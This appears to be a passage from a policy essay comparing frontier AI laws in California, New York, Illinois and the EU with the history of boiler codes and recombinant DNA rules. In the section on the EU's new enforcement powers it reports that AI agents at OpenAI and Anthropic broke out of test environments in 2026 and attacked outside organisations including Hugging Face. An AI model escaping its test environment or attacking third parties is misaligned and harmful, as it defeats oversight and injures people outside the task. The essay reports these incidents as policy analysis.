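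California and New York define a large developer as a company with annual revenue of at least $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The computing threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump has revoked the order, but most state bills still use the threshold.

The threshold was convenient, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly because small models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold, all from xAI or OpenAI. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public a month earlier because it was so good at finding security flaws. But Epoch's figures are outside estimates, and Anthropic evidently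 expects the laws to apply to it, since it has published a separate framework to meet its legal duties.

An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose bringing smaller developers under the law, but legislators dropped the provision. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can add a smaller model directly if it poses a serious enough risk.

### Useful variety or ratified habits

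CSIS finds that state bills that went well beyond industry practice failed, while milder ones that mirrored it became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, but kept the whistleblower protection.

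New York's legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bill, along with a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk. CSIS describes fierce opposition to the evaluation requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's SB 53. Nobody seems to have dropped outside evaluation because a trial showed that it didn't work. In Livermore's terms, legislators had learned something political, namely which provisions would pass. This is good evidence for the reading that lawmakers ratified what companies already did.

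CSIS suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", since New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. "Convergence" is a better term, because the California model didn't prevent a state from requiring more. Illinois legislated later and kept the audit requirement.

On a more favourable reading, lawmakers preserved variety while nobody knew which framework was best. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's rapid revisions support this. If a statute had fixed Anthropic's old threshold for AI research, the company might have had to keep using a measure that gave it an incentive to play down its models' abilities. Companies can also copy one another's published frameworks, and requiring everyone to have one reaches developers that would never have written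 one voluntarily.

Each reading fits part of the evidence, but the case for variety depends on someone finding out which frameworks work. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to tell whether developers keep their promises. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

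Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer pledges to fix all serious flaws within seven days and another pledges to fix them "promptly". If both take ten days, the second is less likely to be penalized, even though both protected the public equally well.

Anthropic keeps the framework that meets its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This may simply be for clarity, because the voluntary policy and the statutes define catastrophic risk differently. But it could also leave the company's more ambitious plans outside the document that a state can enforce. ARI points out that a developer can comply with any of the three laws without showing that its safeguards are adequate.

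### Whether the states can revise their laws

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check what the companies claim.

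This is close to Dorf and Sabel's scheme, in which local freedom comes with a duty to report results. So far California has done more to give companies that freedom than to check the results. Singer and colleagues themselves say that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, with criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to join a state register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

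In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on these laws and to recommend whether outside verification should be mandatory. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that two months later he proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and the power to shut AI systems down in an emergency. He also wants to limit how far AI can improve itself. Legislators had rejected some of these ideas, or Newsom had vetoed them, in the previous two years or so.

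That makes it hard to argue that SB 53 has locked California into its current rules. But the change is still only a proposal, and a change made for political reasons wouldn't show that the state had learned from experience. The law would be working as Singer and colleagues hope if California changed a requirement because incident reports or published risk assessments showed that companies' safeguards were failing.

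In case the federal government sets its own rules, all three state laws also let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A good federal standard could therefore remove some of the duplication without each legislature having to write a new law.

### Voluntary measures and bills in Washington

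The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary measures. After Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, the White House considered reviewing powerful models before their release. But the White House's executive order of June 2026 left early access voluntary, CSIS reports. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

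Companies may have less choice than this suggests. That same month, the government used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models. ARI says the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Officials can act quickly under such a scheme, but other developers learn little from it if officials don't publish the standard a model failed to meet.

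Industry could also agree on a standard without waiting for Congress. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum begin with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To break into a power company's network on its own, for instance, a model would need to find a flaw and write code to exploit it. Developers could test models for each skill and add safeguards as the skills appeared. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization could later turn the list into a formal standard.

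This would make frameworks easier to compare, and it is a narrower task than the one Manheim and colleagues give their audit standards board. But the list would have to be right, because if a model reached the dangerous capability without one of the listed skills, every developer using the standard could miss the warning.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* advocates "reverse federalism," in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. This would spare developers from having to meet different duties in each state. It would also make state laws uniform before anyone has compared the results of different approaches, and a company that likes the present model has an interest in seeing other states copy it.

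A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 took the same core requirements from the states. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed so far but judged that the override would make it do more harm than good. States would lose the power to try stricter rules just as Illinois had begun to.

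Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three further proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Under any of the three, the government could block a model even if the developer had followed its own safety framework.

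### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. A review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why this might help. In the October 2026 review, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tended to agree with the report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

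The two companies set out their terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessors** | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| **Control over publication** | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

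Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators. Its approach with METR should make it easier to notice a problem nobody thought to ask about, because an assessor can follow a lead from one team to another. OpenAI's approach brings in four organisations with different skills, but an agreed scope could leave out the part of the company where the problem is. Requests for delay also matter, because a warning is much less useful after a model's release.

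OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would call this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says rivals then became more interested in those practices. But OpenAI had other reasons to act, because the White House had encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators and legislators were discussing whether to require them.

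Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. If a legislature copied either company's terms now, it would be choosing between them before anyone had compared what the assessors found. It could still ban vetoes on assessors' reports and limit the grounds for redaction, because these protections don't depend on knowing the best way to assess a model. The right amount of access is harder to judge in advance. METR works inside both companies, so it could report which arrangement lets it find more.

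## The European Union's attempt to write standards first

California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws around safety frameworks that companies already had. The European Union tried to write standards first for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties for the companies that make these systems and leaves standards bodies to work out what those duties mean in practice.

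### How a broad duty becomes a technical standard

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting "essential requirements" in law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by requesting harmonised standards, which are European standards that support a particular law. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.

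The Act requires a program that ranks job applicants to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the company selling it can't tell from this which errors to measure or how many are too many. A harmonised standard could specify both. If the company follows the standard, it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers. The company could instead use its own method, but would then have to show that the method was good enough.

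So improvised practice remains legal, but following the standard is less risky. The presumption of conformity gives companies the legal protection that hospitals could only hope to get by doing what their peers do.

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has this effect only once the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that it first checks whether the standard matches the law. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. An attack success rate with no stated number of attempts would fail on the second point. The Commission can refuse to list a poor standard and write its own "common specifications", but it can't dictate a standard's technical content. Its officials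 attend the drafting meetings as non-voting observers.

### Five years of committee work

CEN and CENELEC gave the job to a joint committee called JTC 21.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, about two months after the Commission proposed the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
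| June 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a later deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce a shorter procedure |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission lists EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a timeline from the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. The committee missed the deadline either way, having finished no standards by August 2025 and only one by August 2026. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the standards bodies expected to complete the work in 2026. By October 2026 the other standards were still in development.

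Adam Leon Smith's Substack newsletter gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex, the timetable was tight and the standards bodies had limited resources. JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, had to reach consensus. The Act also included requirements that no existing international work covered.

CEN and CENELEC normally put a draft out for comment, in a stage called the Enquiry, and their members later hold a formal vote on the text. Under the shorter procedure, the two organisations can publish without that vote if the response to the Enquiry is positive. JTC 21 then leaves any comments for the next version, which it is supposed to start immediately, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The two organisations called the procedure exceptional and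 temporary.

The drawback is that the committee could publish a flawed test even if a consumer group pointed out during the Enquiry that it missed errors affecting older job applicants. The arrangement comes close to Dorf and Sabel's rolling rules if the second version arrives soon. There is reason to doubt that it will, because some of the American audit board's "interim" standards have lasted 23 years.

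The first standard covers quality management, including who is responsible for what, how a company documents its work and how it controls a system from design to retirement. It gives companies a clearer route to complying with one article of the Act, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes further and says it "changes everything". Like any management system standard, it doesn't set how safe the product must be. The standards on the product matter more, and companies are still waiting for them.

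### Who writes the standards

The Commission was replying to an inquiry that began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public had a right to know whom the experts represented. The Commission answered that it didn't hold this information. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This doesn't settle whether large companies dominated the work, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The complaint had asked that consultants name their clients.

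The Commission also argued, reasonably, that the work requires industry expertise. It funds groups outside industry too, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the main consumer group in European standardisation and €366,000 to the trade unions' representative, for work on standards of all kinds.

Outsiders can comment on drafts during the Enquiry, but they can't normally read the working papers or find out who argued for what. This makes it harder to learn from the official process than from some of the improvised ones. Anthropic, for example, published its reasons for loosening its safety policy, so critics could attack them. If JTC 21 chooses a weak test, the public may never find out which alternatives it rejected. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for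 AI*, 2026).

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

Without the standards, companies faced legal duties but lacked the detail they needed to meet them. The EU responded by postponing the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
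| AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reasons were that the standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the first duties would have applied, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

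The Commission had originally proposed a flexible start date. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, by the law firm CMS, the duties for sensitive uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Companies with experts on the committee would have had an incentive to draft slowly, because that could have postponed their own duties. Fixed dates remove this incentive, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to postpone the duties again.

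The postponement also enlarges an exemption. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same design afterwards, and need not meet the requirements unless it makes significant changes. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years, and its vendor would have a reason not to improve it. Because the law itself discourages changes, this exemption seems a more likely source of lock-in than anything in the standards. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

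Lawmakers also dropped a plan for a compulsory template for how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027. The stated advantage is that companies can design monitoring to suit their own organisation, and defenders of improvised practice make much the same argument.

### A code for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Commission directs developers to a Code of Practice rather than harmonised standards. By October 2026 it had not yet requested such standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code and published it in July 2025, a little over nine months after work began. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, commented during the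 drafting.

Companies can choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Much of the safety chapter follows the companies' own frameworks, including capability thresholds, matching safeguards and reports on new models. But it adds a requirement that signatories let independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Legislators in California and New York had removed outside evaluation from their bills.

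Some of the Code, such as its eighth commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk, came from outside AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For instance, the board might oversee the risks of a new model, the manager in charge of the model would own them, a risk team would advise and keep watch, and auditors would check that all this was happening. According to the report, the commitment reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries. An early standard-setter can therefore borrow a tested practice even if AI companies haven't settled on one. But companies may still need help understanding a borrowed practice. The report appeared 15 months after the Code and is mostly about the four roles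 because companies most needed clarification there.

The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to show that they comply, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus kept its legal weight limited by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act.

### What the Commission has done with its new powers

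The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

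The Digital Omnibus also lets a company offer commitments when the Commission's AI Office is investigating an AI system the company built on its own general-purpose model. The office can make those commitments binding and fine the company for breaking them. This turns the company's own practice into a rule enforceable against that company alone. The office must publish its decision, so rivals and other regulators can see what it accepted.

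The powers were first tested after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts many model cards, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December, and that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

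It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have contested the Act's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If this reading succeeds, it will support Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles, because a broad duty to assess risks would have covered a danger that a detailed rule might have missed. Otherwise, an early law will have left out a type of accident that harms outsiders before a product exists, and lawmakers will need to amend it.

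### Why the standards are late

JTC 21 may have been late because it had too little settled practice to codify, or because European committees are slow whatever the subject. If a lack of settled practice was the cause, standards on familiar subjects should appear well before standards on new ones, whereas general slowness would make both late.

The only finished standard covers quality management systems. Companies in other industries have run these systems for decades, so it makes sense that this standard came first. It still took more than three years from the Commission's request.

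JTC 21 also had an international standard to start from, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission judged it unsuitable because its overall objective and its definition of "risk" differed from the Act's. ISO standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be a company's commercial objectives. The Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring program wrongly rejects one disabled applicant in ten, the vendor may lose very little, but the rejected applicants lose their chance of a job. A settled practice therefore existed but served a different purpose, which is a narrower problem than having no practice.

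Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because its practices are much older. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, came into force in December 2024. Its first supporting standard appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. In both fields, the first standard came about two years after the law took effect, which suggests the process is slow even where there is plenty to codify. But JTC 21 did no better despite an early start, as the Commission sent its first request more than a year before the AI Act was final.

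The early start may have been less of an advantage than it looks, because JTC 21 was drafting standards for a law whose text was still changing, and the Commission later had to replace its request for them. In the February 2025 drafts, the Commission found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, which is hard to get right if nobody knows which tests work. It also found coordination problems in how the standards fitted together.

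Evidence from outside AI also suggests that the process takes too long. In an evaluation of European standardisation in general, the Commission found that long procedures and the cost of taking part were among the main difficulties for groups representing consumers, workers and the environment.

The Code of Practice took under ten months to draft. Its drafters had company frameworks to build on, and they could settle disputes themselves without the agreement of a large committee. Either advantage could explain the speed, so the Code does not decide the question.

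The slow process is probably enough to explain why all the AI standards are late, but the lack of settled practice may do more to explain why some are later than others. JTC 21's remaining work will help test this. If it finishes the standards on cybersecurity and logging soon but takes years longer on bias and human oversight, unsettled practice will look like the larger obstacle. If it finishes them all at about the same time, the procedure is the better target for reform.

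### Whether early duties made companies do more

Defenders of the European approach can argue that waiting for practice to settle works only if companies develop a practice in the first place. A vendor of hiring software has little commercial reason to study the applicants its product wrongly rejects. A legal duty gives the vendor a reason to do so and makes its competitors pay for the same work. This addresses free-riding more directly than anything in the argument for letting practitioners go first.

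JTC 21's history gives the argument some support. The committee formed soon after the Commission proposed the Act, and it has produced a quality standard that addresses harm to the public, which the existing international standard didn't do. The Code's requirement for outside evaluation also goes beyond what most developers had promised voluntarily. The argument is weaker for safety frameworks, because the leading developers had written theirs before the Code existed. It would help to know how many signatories without a framework published one after signing, and whether companies that sell the same hiring software in Europe and America test it more thoroughly for Europe.

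One early duty did take effect in February 2025, when companies that made or used AI systems had to start ensuring that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, so that companies only had to support the development of that understanding and did not have to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies and the difficulty of applying one obligation to very different organisations, but no finding on whether staff had come to understand AI better or made fewer mistakes. As with the American model cards for health software, officials revised the rule using evidence about its burden but little about its benefits.

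The main duties for high-risk systems have yet to apply, so it is not known how much they will improve the products. Some companies will have prepared for August 2026 anyway, and defenders of legislating early can fairly count that work as a benefit. But those companies paid for compliance up to 16 months earlier than necessary, while competitors that did nothing saved the money. More companies may wait the next time the EU sets a date before the standards exist.

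## How three older fields moved from practice to rules

The European and American rules on AI are too new for us to know much about their long-run results. Steam boilers, genetic engineering and medical research on people are more useful cases, because in all three, practitioners worked out safety procedures that later became rules, and decades have passed since then.

### Steam boilers and the insurers

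In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to insurance records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. No state had a boiler code, so insurers did most of the organised safety work. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first American firm of its kind, opened in 1866.

Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916) that boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, because finding a weak plate cost less than paying for an explosion. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and rated 22,077 of them dangerous.

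An insurer also saw the results from thousands of boilers, which no single factory could do. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* recounts that Hartford turned its experience into a set of standards in 1888, and that the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. The insurer and the manufacturers converged on the same standards without any government order.

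The weak point was that many boilers weren't insured. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, more than any other group, and Fitch blamed their high accident rate partly on poor care. Railway companies mostly didn't insure their locomotive boilers. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* puts the toll in the early 1900s at 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year. There were also many more boilers by then, so these figures don't mean that boilers had become more dangerous.

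### The explosion that inspection couldn't prevent

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) gives the time as 7:50. Part of the building collapsed and burned. Fifty-eight people died and 117 others were injured.

*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's own magazine, The Locomotive, reported that inspectors had examined the boiler since its construction in 1891 and had found no defects on 28 December 1904. Its steel plates overlapped at the seams, and a crack had apparently grown inside the overlap, where nobody could see it. Hartford, as the insurer, had an interest in saying that no inspector could have found the crack, but five experts, two of them state inspectors, told the inquest that no known test would have revealed it. The district attorney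 held nobody criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had devised that type of boiler.

Checking boilers one at a time couldn't fix a fault in the design. Manufacturers already knew how to make a butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under a covering strip. The old seam more likely survived because of price than because of lock-in, since a factory could buy a boiler with a butt joint without waiting for its neighbours to do the same. The butt joint wasn't a complete cure, however. S. F. Jeter noted in *The Causes of Boiler Explosions* (Scientific American Supplement, 1912) that some butt joints had cracked in the same way.

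### Twenty-two stamps on one boiler

Massachusetts set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules after the Brockton explosion, and the board published its rules in 1908, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Jeter wrote that Massachusetts had improved on earlier rules in Philadelphia, and that Ohio and several cities had then copied Massachusetts. States evidently found it harder to muster the will to pass rules than to find good ones to copy. Ohio acted after its own disaster, a May 1910 explosion in Canton that killed 15 to 17 people, according to Farm Collector.

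The rules still differed, most visibly in the safety factor, which is the pressure that would burst a boiler divided by the pressure its owner may use. Suppose a boiler with overlapping seams would burst at 495 pounds per square inch. Using the factors that Cook lists for 1921, its owner could run it at these pressures:

| Age of the boiler | Ohio | California | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 110 | 110 | 99 |
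| Over 10 years | 110 | 104 | 90 |
| Over 20 years | 110 | 90 | 83 |

California and Massachusetts let owners keep their old boilers but made them less useful every few years. This approach is better than the EU's exemption for existing AI systems, which discourages improvements.

Differences like these were a nuisance for manufacturers. Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps, one for each standard it had to meet.

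ASME appointed a committee in 1911 to write a single code. According to ASME, its president, who ran a boiler company, had proposed the idea, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. The committee submitted the code, known as the 1914 edition, in February 1915. In its covering letter, which appears in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), the committee explained that the rules avoided hardship by not "departing too widely from present practice". It also asked for a permanent committee to revise the code and hear all interested parties at least every two years.

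The first code was deliberately modest and came with a plan for improving it. Still, some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. One Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of underhand dealing and of trying to sabotage his company.

The code took effect in California in January 1917. The state kept the insurers' inspections, provided that the inspectors passed a state examination and followed state rules. Cook reports that the largest Californian maker built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, at 30% lower cost, although local manufacturers had feared that Eastern firms would take over the market. Wartime demand may explain part of the growth, but building to one design for many states should lower a factory's costs.

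State and city inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in December 1919 to enforce the code uniformly. By 1921 all nine American jurisdictions in Cook's table, including Massachusetts, which still had its own rules, used a safety factor of 5 for new boilers, but they continued to disagree about old ones.

### How much credit the rules deserve

Boilers and pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America over about ten years from 1992, or just under 13 a year, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*. That is about 97% below the 400 or more deaths a year in the early 1900s, even though the modern figure covers a wider area and more kinds of equipment.

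It is much harder to say how much of this was due to the code, because electric motors also replaced many factory steam engines, and manufacturers gained better steel, welded drums, X-ray inspection and automatic controls. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, credits codes and standards for the reliability of modern vessels, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. There seems to be no study that isolates the effect of the 1914 code. States adopted boiler rules at different times (Massachusetts published its rules in 1908, and California's took effect in 1917), so a historian with good records could compare explosions per boiler before and after each state's law.

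*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates the rate of steamboat explosions on the western rivers per million person-miles travelled. The rate fell from about 0.080 in 1825 to 0.010 in 1850, with sharp jumps in between. A count of explosions alone would hide much of this improvement, because river traffic grew more than thirtyfold over the same years.

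Congress passed two safety laws in this period. The first, in 1838, had no measurable effect. It required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no criteria, and the boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit. Under the second, in 1852, owners no longer paid inspectors. The law required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also limited working pressure and introduced licences for engineers. From 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate averaged about 63% below the level predicted from the earlier trend.

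Better pumps and gauges, which came into wide use at about the same time, may account for some of that drop. Practitioners were already making boilers safer. The law that required inspections without specifying what they should involve added no detectable improvement, but the law that required a specific test probably helped a good deal.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that research may have mattered more than either law. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, and its team blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Boat owners probably wouldn't have paid for such work themselves, because each could benefit from it without paying. Few people on the rivers read the findings. The institute printed 500 copies besides the version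 in its journal, and confusion persisted until 1849, when a federal report containing long extracts was printed in 10,000 copies.

### Recombinant DNA: starting strict

Molecular biologists tried to set rules before the first accident, whereas boiler rules came after thousands of explosions. By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and make people ill. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of those doing the work were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

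In 1974 leading researchers published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* calling for a voluntary pause until an international meeting could assess the risks. Individual scientists organised that meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

The participants couldn't learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. *Trust in Science* quotes one of those present complaining about this. Their answer was that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

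The barriers were either physical, such as sealed cabinets that keep organisms in the laboratory, or biological, meaning the organisms themselves were weakened to keep them from surviving outside it. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 escapes from a laboratory and one escaped bacterium in a million survives. If the barriers fail independently, one bacterium in 10 billion escapes and survives. For a riskier gene, the researchers could move to a more secure laboratory where only one in a million escapes, which lowers the combined figure to one in a trillion.

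Nobody had reliable numbers of this kind in 1975, but the Asilomar proposals made guesses acceptable as a starting point because everybody knew they were guesses. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* describes how, under the proposals, people would begin with intuitive risk estimates and re-examine the containment levels as knowledge improved.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the principles into guidelines in 1976. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that institutions with NIH money had to set up local biosafety committees. Under NIH policy, these committees have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. By 1979, the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control had a framework of four biosafety levels for laboratories. Local committees therefore didn't have to invent their own scale of danger, which hospital AI committees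 often have to do.

### Why the NIH could relax its guidelines

The NIH soon loosened the guidelines as scientists came to understand the risks better. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, the agency gave local bodies more responsibility for administering them, cut duplicate reviews and exempted some types of experiment.

Several things made the requirements easy to relax. They were conditions on grants, so the NIH could change them without asking Congress. They sorted experiments by level, so officials could move one type to a lower level without reconsidering the rest. The permitted experiments also produced evidence about the forbidden ones. If work at a middle level went on for years without trouble, a committee had some reason to allow slightly riskier work at that level.

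The people with the most influence also wanted the rules relaxed. Researchers had to work under strict containment, so they had a strong incentive to collect evidence that they didn't need it. That incentive is useful when a rule starts out too strict. If the rule had started out too lax, the same researchers would have had much less reason to look for hazards, and we can't tell from this episode whether the NIH would have tightened its guidelines as readily as it relaxed them.

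In 1976, the European Molecular Biology Organization compared the American and British guidelines and left each country to choose, while the European Science Foundation recommended the British ones. In January 1977, the foundation created a liaison committee that included the NIH and Canada's Medical Research Council, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. Regulators therefore had a place to exchange what they learned before they had a common rule, which is roughly the order that Dorf and Sabel recommend.

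Critics object that the scientists decided what the discussion was about. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the American debate, describes questions that were open at the time, including whether altered organisms could endanger public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of people. Asilomar's two principles address only the first question, because they concern containment, which has no bearing on whether people should alter human embryos.

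The meeting included lawyers, doctors and journalists, and a narrow question is easier to answer in four days. That evidence alone doesn't justify calling the narrow question an oversight or a trick, but limiting the question had a drawback either way.

The NIH later extended its guidance to human gene therapy and the release of altered organisms into the environment, so others had to take up some of the neglected questions.

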